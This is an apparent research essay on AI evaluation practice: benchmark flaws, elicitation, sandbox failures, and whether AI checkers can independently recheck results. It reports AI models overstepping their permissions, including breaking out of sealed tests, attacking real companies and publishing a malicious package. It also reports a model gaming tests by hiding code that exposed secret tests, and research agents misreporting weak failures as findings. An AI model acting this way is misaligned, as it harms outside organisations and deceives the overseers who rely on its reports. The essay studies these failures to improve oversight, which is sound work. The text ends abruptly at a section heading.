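Testing AI models is less settled work than looking for growths in a patient or correcting a ledger. Testers have to decide what to look for, build a test that would reveal it, and then decide whether to believe the result. This takes at least six abilities: turning a feared harm into a task, judging whether the task measures that harm, getting the model to show what it can do (elicitation), keeping the test environment sealed, noticing oddities in transcripts, and judging what a score means. In 2026, human decisions like these changed several prominent results, and one choice about scoring could change an estimate by a factor of more than 20.

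### From a feared harm to a task

To test whether AI agents might attack outsiders, a tester has to choose a situation that would bring the behaviour out and decide which actions count as an attack. OpenAI had to do this after July 2026, when its models broke out of a sealed test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data. Its staff built a test that gives a model a difficult or impossible task, and recorded whether the model went beyond the target it had permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time when it ran without the commercial product's safeguards, while its successor, GPT-6 Astra, never did.

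Making the task hard or impossible was the important choice, because a model that can succeed by permitted means has little reason to try others. An easier version might have produced no violations from either model. A test based on one incident mainly measures whether a model repeats that kind of incident, so despite the 0% result, Astra might still exceed its permission in a situation that nobody had thought to test.

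Testers also choose how hard a task should be. El Filali and Bedar (2026), in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, recommend that the best models score between 0.1% and 10% on a new benchmark, which leaves room to measure later progress. This is good advice for tracking a field, but an inspectorate checking a limit would need the difficulty to match the point at which a model becomes dangerous, even if every current model passes or none does. Finding that point takes someone who understands the harm. People probably learn to design tasks mostly by writing them and watching models complete them in unintended ways.

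### Whether the task measures the harm

A task can look right and still measure something other than the intended skill. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used programming test, gives a model a description of a bug in real software and checks its fix with hidden tests. When OpenAI created it in 2024, three experienced engineers reviewed each of 1,699 candidate problems, and 500 were kept. Scores later rose more slowly, from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI's staff wondered whether the remaining failures were due to the models' limitations or to flaws in the test.

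OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that an older model, o3, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and another team rechecked whatever they flagged. The reviewers found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems. Most often, the hidden tests required details that the description left out. One problem's tests required a function called "get_annotation", so a model that fixed the bug properly but used another name would fail. In other cases, the tests covered several bugs but the description mentioned only one.

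The faulty problems make up 82 of the full 500, or about 16%. If none of them could be solved fairly, the highest score a model could earn fairly would be about 84%, and the best models were already close to that. Someone who looked only at the scores could have concluded that AI progress in programming was slowing, when the test was running out of fairly solvable problems.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then had to withdraw the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes the second audit, in which AI did much more of the work. An automated filter flagged 286 of 731 tasks as possibly broken. AI agents investigated those tasks by running code and studying failed attempts, and a researcher made the final judgement on each. Separately, five engineers reviewed every flagged task. The agents and the researcher judged 200 tasks to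 be broken, compared with 249 for the engineers.

The two reviews differed most on how often tests check too little and so let an incomplete repair pass. Engineers chose this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, while the agents chose it in 4.1%. If the engineers were right, the agents were weakest at finding the faults that make a model look more capable than it is. Roughly 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro were broken, yet the best score was 80.3%, so the leading model must have passed some of the broken tasks. Both reviews covered only the tasks the filter had flagged, so neither could find faults in the other 445.

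In mathematics, AI helped find errors that experts had missed. *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) introduced hundreds of unpublished problems written and reviewed by expert mathematicians. Second reviews of a random sample suggested that about 1 in 20 problems contained an error. In May 2026, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that a thorough human review would follow. By 12 June, Epoch AI had corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*.

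Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) notes that all the models scored higher on the corrected version, but their ranking stayed similar. An inspectorate could therefore have used the old test to find the strongest model with little loss of accuracy, but if it had used the test to check models against a fixed limit, it could have cleared one that was over the limit because the old scores were too low.

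People can settle such questions only if they know the subject. For a later set of mathematical problems, Epoch AI directed an AI to translate 18 conjectures into Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. The computer's check is sound only if the translation is correct. Epoch AI's staff reviewed the translations but warned that they were not Lean experts and that errors might remain.

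### Elicitation

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small puzzle games whose rules a model has to work out by playing. GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8% on it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes this score as puzzling, because the same model had solved an old open problem in mathematics and finished a Pokémon game. OpenAI staff read some of the model's attempts and saw it reasoning at length about each move and making little progress.

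The harness turned out to be deleting the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. Once the record grew past 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. OpenAI's staff kept the reasoning and used summaries instead of dropping old moves. The score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text.

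They knew what the model could do elsewhere, which made the low score suspicious, and they knew that OpenAI had trained it to work with its earlier reasoning visible to it. An outside inspector might not know either of these things. But they also had an interest in finding a higher score. An inspector needs enough skill to accept such a correction when it is sound and to reject it when the developer's harness does part of the work that the test is supposed to measure.

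ARC Prize, the foundation behind the benchmark, now reports results from both kinds of harness. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gave these scores for the newer model, at different settings for how much it reasons:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Harness with OpenAI's memory features |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
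| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

ARC Prize uses the standard harness to compare models under equal conditions, and the other harness to see how well a model performs with the features its developer built for it. An inspectorate worried about misuse would care more about the result with those features, since anyone who uses the model through OpenAI can use them too. But that harness carries forward reasoning that ARC Prize can't see, so the tester gets the higher score but knows less about how the model reached it.

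Oddly, Astra also did twice as well in the standard column with no reasoning as with a little. This may be because a model without private reasoning puts more of its thinking into the visible notes, which the standard harness preserves. ARC Prize doesn't discuss the pattern, and a tester would have to read the attempts to check this explanation. A tester who ran Astra only at "low" would have reported a score of 17.5%, even though the model could nearly complete the benchmark.

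### Keeping the test sealed

In cyber evaluations, models attack computer systems, so a tester has to make sure they can reach only the systems built for the test. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes what happened when this failed. Claude models were doing capture-the-flag exercises in an environment run by a partner company, Irregular. According to the instructions, the models had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

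In four runs, the made-up target company had the same name as a real website. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company, took credentials and got into a database. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry. The package stayed there for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

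The two victims Anthropic had reached had not noticed the intrusions. Anthropic found them only because OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face on 21 July prompted it to look for similar incidents. It started searching 141,006 evaluation runs on 23 July and had identified all three incidents by the next day, which suggests that software did most of the sorting. The incidents involved only six runs, so a random sample of 1,000 would have had about a 4% chance of including any of them. People decided what to search for, and they did so three months after the earliest incidents.

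Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. The company now wants testers to check that configuration before each evaluation and to have the model try to break out under close supervision. It also wants them to confirm that the task can be solved, because agents that can't reach their target often look for another way, which is how two of the three incidents began.

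Another new rule is that testers should write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". The second sentence is a claim about the environment, and it can mislead the model if it's false. Mythos 5 at first reasoned that publishing the package would be wrong on the real internet, then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation. A tester who had never seen a model treat a false statement in its instructions as evidence might not think the difference mattered.

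### Oddities in transcripts

A surprising success can reveal as much about a fault as a failure can. OpenAI noticed that its model GPT-5.2 had solved 31 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its staff considered almost impossible. One task, involving the Django software, required an option called "edit_only" that the task description did not ask for. The model's written reasoning included a recollection that this option might have been added in Django 4.1 or 4.2, so the model had apparently learned about the solution in training.

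OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models from different companies to see what they remembered of each task, and another model graded the answers. People reviewed the clearest cases by hand. Every model tested could reproduce an original repair or exact details of a problem for at least some tasks. AI did most of this search, but people started it because they had an opinion about which tasks were too hard and were therefore surprised.

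Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* describes a less clear case, in which GPT-5.4 Pro solved a research-level math problem that no model had solved before, apparently with the help of a 2011 preprint that offered a shortcut. Whether this should count depends on the purpose of the test. The solution is weak evidence of original mathematical reasoning, but a tester worried about what a model can help people achieve would probably count it, since a user could search the literature too. Scores can also be too low. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* describes an earlier evaluation in which staff found faults in two problems and had to credit several models with answers that the scorer had rejected.

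El Filali and Bedar think the most important activity in evaluation is usually reading transcripts by hand and sorting the failures into types. A person learns what looks odd by reading many transcripts in which nothing is wrong. But human review isn't enough. When Anthropic reviewed its models' training environments, it found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct automated warnings as false alarms, which left flawed environments in use longer.

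### What a score means

METR, an organisation that tests AI models independently of their developers, often summarises a model's ability as a time horizon. A 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the model completes half the time. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same harness. For example, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed a task's secret tests, and in another task it extracted source code that gave away the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

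| How METR counts a cheating attempt | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure, its standard rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Each rule has a flaw. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure can understate the model's ability, because the model might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting it as a success gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Leaving out such attempts removed all the data for several of the long tasks from which METR would have learned the most. A larger sample would not settle which rule is right, because the uncertainty is about what the attempts measure.

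METR considered none of the three figures robust. It concluded from other benchmark results and the long-term trend that the model was not far beyond others of its time and could not fully automate AI research. OpenAI had supplied those benchmark results and had the right to review METR's report before publication. METR says nobody should treat the arrangement as robust formal oversight. An inspectorate that had to defend a similar conclusion to a suspicious state would need supporting evidence of its own.

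METR also drew a conclusion that required judgement rather than calculation. It was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had detected the model's bad behaviour, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse behaviour. If a future model misbehaved much less, METR might worry more, since the model could have learned to hide its misbehaviour.

Readers without this kind of judgement can misinterpret correct figures. After Astra's release, many people compared its 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different harnesses. On the same harness, Astra scored 62.7%. The news site TNW admits in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own coverage had made the comparison without a warning. Testers learn this caution by predicting results, being wrong and finding out why, so someone who only receives finished scores has little chance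 to develop it.

### Know-how that instructions do not carry

Tacit knowledge is know-how that written instructions do not convey. In his 1974 paper *The TEA Set*, the sociologist Harry Collins studied British laboratories that were trying to build a new kind of gas laser, which a Canadian laboratory had already built and described in print. None of the groups he studied got a laser to work from written sources alone. Those that succeeded had been in contact with people who had a working one.

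Even the people who had the knowledge were not always aware of it. Some of the laser's electrical connections had to be short. Builders who copied the layout of a working laser got this right without realising that it mattered, so they could not have included it in a set of instructions.

Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995) that if people stopped designing and testing nuclear weapons for long enough, the judgement this work requires would die out with those who had it. A state that later wanted the weapons would have to reinvent part of the skill, even if the documents survived. The American weapons designers they interviewed had detailed records and computer programs that simulated an explosion, but the programs were approximations, and designers needed judgement to know how far to trust them. They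 developed this judgement by working with experienced colleagues and comparing their predictions with the results of real tests.

Testers could write down much of the tacit know-how in the AI cases once something had gone wrong. Anthropic's rule about wording is now on a checklist, just as a laser builder can write down "keep the leads short" once he knows it. The ability to notice the next such problem is harder to write down. OpenAI's staff could publish the two settings that had held back their model, but they could not have learned from a list of settings that 7.8% was too low.

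### What copying the code leaves out

Unlike a laser, though, evaluation code can be copied exactly, including the parts whose importance nobody has noticed. Epoch AI publishes the full instructions for its FrontierMath tests, down to the version numbers of eight software libraries and the point at which a model must submit an answer. An inspectorate could store all this and run the same test years later. This is a strong objection to the comparison with lasers when the task is to rerun a known test on a similar model, and it means that an inspectorate could lose many manual skills without harm.

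But a perfect copy of a test's code includes its faults. Every laboratory that downloaded SWE-bench Verified also got the tests that rejected correct repairs. The ARC-AGI-3 harness ran as designed while it discarded the model's reasoning, and would have done so on any computer. Code also leaves out agreements between people, such as who was supposed to cut off the internet in Anthropic's tests. And the same code may measure something different when a new model arrives, because the model has seen the answers in training or needs another kind of memory. To decide what to change, someone then has to know why the original testers made each choice. The weapons designers' programs were also easy to copy, but people who knew when to doubt them were still needed.

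AI testers have a harder time than the laser builders noticing their own mistakes. A laser builder knows he still has something to learn when his laser doesn't work, but a badly built evaluation usually still produces a score, so the tester may not realize that anything is wrong.

Inspectors of AI models can learn from tests much more easily than nuclear weapons designers can. The United States stopped explosive nuclear tests in 1992, so new designers there could no longer learn from them. An inspector can run a model as often as the budget allows and see the results within hours or days. Skill at testing AI models should therefore be easier to rebuild than skill at weapons design, as long as someone notices that it has been lost.

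### Which parts would probably fade first

Nobody has measured how these six abilities change when agents take over routine evaluation. The order below is an inference from the cases above and from the studies of pilots and doctors. It assumes that agents run the tests and read the transcripts, while people still set goals and sign reports.

| Ability | Practice that people would still get | Likely loss |
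|---|---|---|
| Noticing oddities in transcripts | Only what the agents flag | Early, and hard to see |
| Elicitation | Little, unless a result is disputed | Early, mainly because models change |
| Keeping the test sealed | Occasional set-up and incidents | Mixed, since software can do many of the checks |
| Judging whether a task measures the harm | Some, when people design or audit tests | Slower |
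| Judging what a score means | Regular, but from summaries | Slower, though the quality may slip |
| Turning a feared harm into a task | Regular, if people keep this job | Last |

Reading transcripts comes first because people learn it from the routine work that agents would take over. An inspector who sees only flagged passages forgets what ordinary attempts look like, and her reports would not show it. The airline pilots likewise did worst at work that the computer normally did for them.

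Skill in elicitation would decline mainly by going out of date, because the settings that got the best performance from last year's model might not work for one with a new kind of memory.

Task design should be the skill that people keep longest, because most plans for automated evaluation leave it to them. But whoever made OpenAI's new task impossible to complete needed to know what agents do when they get stuck, and people learn that from transcripts. Park and colleagues also found that AI suggestions gave their auditors new ideas for attacks but could narrow what the auditors tried next. An inspector who always started from an agent's suggestions might still produce many tasks, but only of a kind that the agent could have generated itself.

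This ranking applies to experienced staff. A recruit who started with task design and score reports would practise the abilities at the bottom of the table without having learned the ones at the top. Most of the ranking would be wrong if studies showed that people learn as much from an agent's summaries as from raw transcripts.

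## What an independent recheck requires, and whether a second AI could supply it

An automated inspectorate would need its staff's testing skills mainly to check the software's results. An independent recheck repeats all or part of a test with people and tools that are not prone to the same errors as the first test, so asking the same AI agent whether it is sure does not count.

### Rescoring, rerunning and testing anew

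The easiest recheck is rescoring, in which somebody rereads the transcripts of the original test and judges again whether each attempt succeeded. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), maintainers of software projects reviewed AI-written repairs that had passed the automated tests of SWE-bench Verified, and would have rejected many of them. Because maintainers are not perfectly consistent, METR adjusted the results using their judgments of the reference repairs.

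Rescoring can reveal that a scorer misread an attempt or overlooked cheating. A careful reader may also notice that the model lacked a tool, but cannot tell from the transcript what the model would have done with one. A new scorer needs the full record. In Ren and Ahn's audit, AI graders had seen only about 6% of the text of some reports, and another grader given the same extracts would probably have agreed with them.

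Rerunning means repeating the same tasks in the same harness to get new attempts. It shows how much of a result was luck, which can be a lot. In *Neurodata Without Boredom* (Zhang and Branson, 2026), AI agents converted the data of eight neuroscience papers into a common format, three times each. An agent's grade varied between attempts by at least one step on a five-step scale for over 20% of the subtasks, and by three steps for roughly 5%, for instance from matching the expert's solution to being wrong.

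A rerun also needs enough attempts. Claude Mythos Preview completed AISI's practice network attack in three of ten attempts. If its true success rate was 30%, three more attempts would all fail about 34% of the time (0.7³), and ten would all fail about 3% of the time. An inspector who ran only three attempts and saw them all fail would have little reason to doubt the original result.

But a rerun repeats every fault built into the test. OpenAI found that models were more likely to pass SWE-bench Verified tasks if they had seen the problems in training, and they would have the same advantage in a rerun. Rerunning a test on another state's model also requires access to that model. Scher and Thiergart discuss a related idea in which a verifier reruns some of the computing jobs that a state has declared. This would have to happen in a data centre that all parties trust not to leak secrets, which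 Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

The most thorough recheck is a new test of the same ability. Another team starts from the same feared harm, writes its own tasks, and builds its own harness and scorer. This takes the longest, and the result can be hard to interpret because two sound tests may disagree if they measure slightly different things.

| Fault in the original result | Rescoring | Rerunning | New test |
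|---|---|---|---|
| Scorer misjudged an attempt | Reveals it, with a different scorer | Only with a different scorer | Perhaps, if the results conflict |
| Lucky or unlucky attempts | No | Yes | Partly |
| Forged transcript | Only if the forgery leaves signs | Yes | Yes |
| Missing tool or too little time | Sometimes, but not how much it mattered | No | Yes, with a better harness |
| Model saw the answers in training | Sometimes | No | Yes, with unpublished tasks |
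| Tasks miss the feared harm | Sometimes | No | Yes, if the designers understand the harm |
| State supplied the wrong model | No | No | No |

Testing cannot show that the model an inspectorate tested is the one in use. The inspectorate would need evidence from another source, such as security features in the chips.

### Errors that two checks share

A common-cause failure is an error that affects two checks at once because they share a component, method or assumption. This happened to the 747 pilots when a single blockage made every airspeed display wrong in the same way.

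A new benchmark can share the old one's faults. SWE-Bench Pro was meant to improve on SWE-bench Verified and had new problems and longer tasks, but it also took its tasks from the history of real software projects and had the same kind of fault. OpenAI points out that programmers write the tests in such projects to confirm one particular change, so the tests may reject other correct solutions.

When OpenAI audited SWE-Bench Pro, the engineers formed their own judgement of each task before they saw the software's analysis, so their review was partly independent of the software's. But the same automated filter chose the tasks for both reviews. To check the filter, reviewers would have had to examine a random sample of the 445 tasks it had passed.

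### How many results to check

How large should such a sample be? Suppose that a share p of a large set of results is faulty and an inspector picks results at random. If she spots a fault with probability s whenever she looks at a faulty result, each check finds a fault with probability ps and finds nothing with probability 1 − ps. The chance that n independent checks all find nothing is (1 − ps)ⁿ, so the chance of finding at least one fault is:

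1 − (1 − ps)ⁿ

If 3% of the results are faulty (p) and the inspector spots 90% of the faults she looks at (s), ps is 0.027. For a 95% chance of finding at least one fault, she must check ln 0.05 / ln(1 − 0.027) results, which rounds up to 110. If she spots only 60%, she must check 165. The number required is close to 3/(ps).

Those 165 results would contain about five faulty ones, of which she would spot about three. If she found none, she could conclude that fewer than 3% of all the results were probably faulty, but only if she does spot 60% of faults. An inspectorate that has never measured what share of faults its inspectors spot cannot draw this conclusion from a sample in which they found no faults.

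If inspectors cannot recognise a certain kind of fault, s is zero for that kind and no number of checks will find it. An average s can hide this. Suppose one broken component caused all the faults, and there is a two-in-three chance that the inspector can spot its effects 90% of the time and a one-in-three chance that she can't spot them at all. Her average s is 0.6, so the formula gives a 95% chance of success after 165 checks. Her actual chance is 66%, and more checks can never raise it above 67%. The formula is wrong here because her checks are not independent. If she misses the fault once for lack of knowledge, she will miss it every time.

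The sample must also be random, so the inspected state can't be the one to choose which transcripts to hand over. Even a random sample is likely to miss rare faults unless it is very large. Anthropic's models attacked real organisations in six of 141,006 runs. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of those six, an inspector who spotted 90% of the faults in the transcripts they read would have had to read more than 60,000 transcripts.

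### The case for letting AI check AI

No inspectorate could have people read 60,000 runs, and even 165 transcripts of thirty pages each come to almost 5,000 pages. Software can read all 60,000. An AI reader that spots only 28% of faults would need to read 356 transcripts to match a person who spots 60% and reads 165, but it might still cost much less. An inspectorate can make up for a weaker checker by checking more transcripts, as long as s, the share of faults the checker spots, is above zero.

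AI checkers are also improving, and human inspectors will not improve nearly as fast. AI checkers have already helped Epoch AI find errors in FrontierMath that expert mathematicians had missed. OpenAI argues that test flaws are easier to detect than they were a short time ago, because models can now inspect instructions, tests and attempts much more deeply.

Models may eventually do things that people cannot judge, which would make checking them the "impossible task" that Bainbridge described. If a future model broke into a network by a method no inspector understood, an inspector's approval of the result would be a formality.

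Adding a person can make the result worse. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) pooled the results of experiments on people working with generative AI. People with AI did about 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone. But in the experiments that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did about 0.35 standard deviations worse than either the people alone or the AI alone, whichever did better.

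An inspectorate persuaded by these arguments would stop paying to keep its staff in practice. It would buy AI checkers from several companies, have them check one another's work, and investigate only where they disagreed. Nobody has tested this arrangement on evaluations of dangerous abilities, but there is evidence on most of its assumptions.

### How AI checkers compare with people

Zhang and Branson provide the most useful comparison, because their task resembles checking an evaluation. An agent that converts a data set makes many small decisions, such as which trials to leave out, and a wrong one can spoil the data while the program still runs. Two people independently graded 1,236 of these decisions. Claude Code and Codex, coding agents from two different companies, then graded the same decisions with the same criteria.

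The correlation between the agents' grades and the human grades was only about 0.25, compared with 0.61 between the two people. When the agents also received an expert's solution, it rose to about 0.50. Zhang and Branson also tried a common way to seek independence, having one company's agents judge the work of another company's agents, and found no evidence that it helped.

The table uses their figures in the detection formula, on the assumption that 3% of results are faulty. Like their analysis, it treats the first person's grades as correct. The last column gives the number of sound results that the checker would wrongly flag during the recheck.

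| Checker | Share of faults spotted (s) | Checks for a 95% chance of finding one | Expected false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second person | 0.60 | 165 | 9 |
| Claude Code, unaided | 0.28 | 356 | 28 |
| Codex, unaided | 0.56 | 177 | 37 |
| Claude Code with expert's solution | 0.72 | 138 | 27 |
| Codex with expert's solution | 0.86 | 115 | 34 |

Codex found almost as many faults as the second person did, but it also flagged about four times as many sound results, and somebody would have to check those. When given the expert's solution, both agents found more faults than the second person. This is good evidence that AI can help an expert check more work once the expert has worked out the right answer. An inspectorate testing a new model would often have no such answer, since the purpose of the test is to find out what the model can do.

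The second person missed 40% of the faults that the first had found, which suggests that people are not a reliable standard for checking. The agents that did the conversions in the main experiment ran on older models, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Newer models did the conversions better, so the gap in checking may have narrowed.

Other results look more favourable to AI at first. Vaccaro and colleagues used AI agents running on OpenAI models for nearly all of their literature review. An audit agent running on another company's model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, then rechecked 30 randomly chosen papers at each stage. It agreed with 90% of the decisions on which abstracts to keep and 83% of those made after reading the full text. It found no wrong numbers in the data from 30 papers.

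High agreement is easy to achieve when most cases have the same answer. The pipeline rejected about 84% of the abstracts and 83% of the papers that reached the full-text stage, so an auditor that rejected everything without reading it would have agreed with the pipeline at those same rates. The real auditor's agreement rate is therefore weak evidence that it could have spotted a mistake, although most of its disagreements may have been harmless, since they involved borderline abstracts and papers that it could not open.

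Finding no errors in the data from 30 papers also gives limited reassurance. By the detection formula, even an auditor who never missed an error could be 95% confident only that fewer than about 10% of the papers contained one. If the auditor caught only 60% of errors, that limit would rise to about 16%. Vaccaro and colleagues present their checks only as a sanity check and warn that models from different families may make similar errors.

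*Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI can come close to experts if experts train it carefully. The researchers asked specialists how they judge AI-written news answers, turned their reasoning into written standards, and adjusted AI judges until they reproduced the specialists' verdicts. On political neutrality, the judge scored 0.86 out of 1 on F1, a measure that falls when a judge misses cases or raises false alarms. Judges without this preparation did much worse. The white paper comes from a company that builds such judges, and it concerns news, not hacking. The method also depends on specialists who can say what a good answer looks like, and an inspectorate would need them again whenever the models changed.

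### Where agents still fell short

An inspector who rechecks a finding that a model can't do a task has to decide whether the testers tried hard enough. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes agents making a similar decision. The researchers gave each of two agents, both running on Claude Opus 4.8, the central question of an unpublished research paper, six days, $3,000 for model use and additional money for computing. The original authors then graded the agents' papers.

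The researchers rejected both papers. The agents had done all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, and had started from ideas much like the researchers' own. But they gave up on those ideas after small, weak experiments and reported the failures as findings. Neither agent spent even half of its $3,000. One tried a few signals from inside a model, found that none worked and concluded that no useful signal existed. A reviewer called this conclusion "a huge leap".

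An agent that tested a model for dangerous abilities in this way would make a few half-hearted attempts and then report that the model was safe. Another AI might notice. The AI reviewers in the experiment raised many of the same criticisms as the authors, and the agents' own reviewer never accepted a draft in about fifteen rounds. But that reviewer listed the fatal problems alongside many minor ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of running better experiments. Since both papers were bad, Kirgis and colleagues could not tell whether the AI reviewers recognised bad work or would have rejected any paper.

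Two papers are a very small sample, and the authors knew that AI had written what they were grading. A further run on one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, failed in similar ways. The experiment gives reason to doubt agents' judgement about when to stop looking, at least in mid-2026, but not their ability to rerun a test, since nearly all of the colleagues surveyed beforehand had underestimated the agents' engineering.

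### Whether models from different makers fail differently

If AI checkers made mistakes independently of one another, an inspectorate could simply use more checkers. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested whether they do, using nine models from seven companies. Each model read pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The answer chosen by most of 100 people counted as correct.

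The number of independent votes that such a panel is worth depends on the average correlation between its members' errors, φ:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

With nine judges (k = 9) and an average correlation of 0.391, the panel was equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. Adding more judges of the same kind would hardly help, because the equivalent number of independent votes cannot exceed 1/0.391, or about 2.6. The panel chose the correct answer 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best member alone. Kohli estimates that independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%.

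Unanimous verdicts were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% expected if the judges had been independent. An inspectorate that investigated only when its checkers disagreed would miss all of these errors. Using models from different companies gave little protection, because errors were almost as strongly correlated between companies as within them. Each of the three most similar pairs of models came from two different companies.

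If an inspectorate has two checkers that each miss 40% of faults, and their errors are independent, 16% of faults would escape both. If their misses had a correlation of 0.39, about 25% would escape both (0.16 + 0.39 × 0.24). The second checker would still be worth having, but it would be less useful than if its errors were independent.

Kohli used some older models and only simple classification tasks. The human benchmark may also have exaggerated the problem, because if most people misread an item, their reading would count as correct. The same benchmark favors human panels in his other comparison, where he estimates they were worth 4.0 to 5.8 votes.

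Better models make fewer mistakes, but the available evidence suggests that a larger proportion of those mistakes may be shared with other models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that errors were more alike among accurate models, and also among models from the same developer.

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) finds correlated errors even between two different kinds of AI judge, general language models and specialised "decision models". Using more expensive versions did not remove the correlation. The judges may have shared a flaw from training, or the human raters may have followed conventions that were not given to the judges, and the study could not separate these explanations. If the conventions were the cause, writing them down would fix much of the problem.

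### What a person could still add

A human checker can be useful even if they miss more faults than the AI. An AI that misses 20% of faults and a person who misses 40% would together miss 8% if their errors were independent. If the person caught only faults the AI had already caught, the two would still miss 20%. The case for human skill depends on how many of the AI's misses a person would catch, and none of these studies measured that.

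People share errors too. Several mathematicians could approve the same faulty FrontierMath problem, and inspectors who learned the job from one agent's reports might all have its blind spots. People are also inconsistent. Kirgis and colleagues cite two experiments in which NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had separate committees judge the same papers, and the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. When reviewers disagree, everybody can at least see that the case is doubtful, but a shared error gives no such sign. A human recheck is therefore most useful when the inspector has practised on raw transcripts and reaches her own verdict before seeing the AI's.

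The inspector's independence also answers much of the objection that adding people makes results worse. Vaccaro and colleagues combined experiments in which people and AI worked on a task together. Results tended to be better where people and AI divided the work, though this pattern may have other causes. An inspector doing an independent recheck would work separately from the AI.

The argument that models will exceed human judgement is stronger for some faults than for others. An inspector can discover that a package was missing or that the harness had deleted the model's memory without being a better hacker than the model, but she would need to know a great deal about hacking to judge whether a better-equipped model would have found a way in. As models improve, people will probably lose the ability to make that judgement before they lose the ability to find the simpler faults, and practice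 may not prevent this.

States may also refuse to trust a finding that no person can reproduce. If an inspectorate accused China of breaking a limit based only on results from two American models, China could reasonably suspect the models. Goldfarb and colleagues argue that AI companies cannot credibly grade their own products, and governments would have even less reason to trust a rival's software. Park and colleagues found a milder version of this concern among four specialists who review audit findings. The specialists wanted to be able to reproduce a successful attack after a fix, and they thought the auditing agents themselves needed evaluation.

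Supporters of AI checking can reply that each state could run its own checker on the same transcripts. For some findings, such as a retrieved flag or a mathematical proof written in Lean, a simple check would be enough, so nobody would need to trust an AI. Scher and Thiergart see great value in an evaluator AI that all parties trust, because it could examine a model without revealing the model's secrets, but they think getting one depends on favourable developments in AI.

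These replies work best when the finding is that a model can do something. If one state's checker concludes that a model cannot carry out an attack and another's concludes that the testers gave up too early, there is no captured flag for the two sides to examine. Somebody has to find out why the checkers disagree and explain it to both governments. A third AI might do this well, but the side it ruled against would have an obvious reason to reject its answer.

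On present evidence, an inspectorate could let AI do most rescoring and rerunning, with people checking samples. It should not rely on AI alone to decide whether a test was fair, or treat agreement between several companies' models as an independent recheck.

### A test that could settle the question

Researchers could settle much of this with one experiment. They would collect evaluation results with known faults, including some that were discovered only later, because planted faults cover only what somebody has thought of. AI checkers from several companies would review the results, as would two groups of human testers working without AI. One group would be in regular practice, and the other would have supervised software for a year or more. The researchers would then take the faults that every AI missed and count how many each human group caught.

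If practised testers caught almost none of the faults that AI checkers missed, the claim that human testing skill is obsolete would be largely right. To show with 95% confidence that testers catch fewer than 5% of such faults, an experiment would need at least 59 that the testers missed too (0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05). The result would also have to hold for the next generation of models, which may produce new kinds of fault.

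If practised testers caught a substantial share, say a fifth, and the out-of-practice group caught far fewer, an inspectorate would have good reason to pay for regular practice. If both groups did equally well, human checkers would still be worth having, but regular practice would not be worth its cost. None of these results could show whether governments would accept a finding checked only by machines.

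## How chemical, nuclear-test and nuclear inspectorates keep rarely used skills

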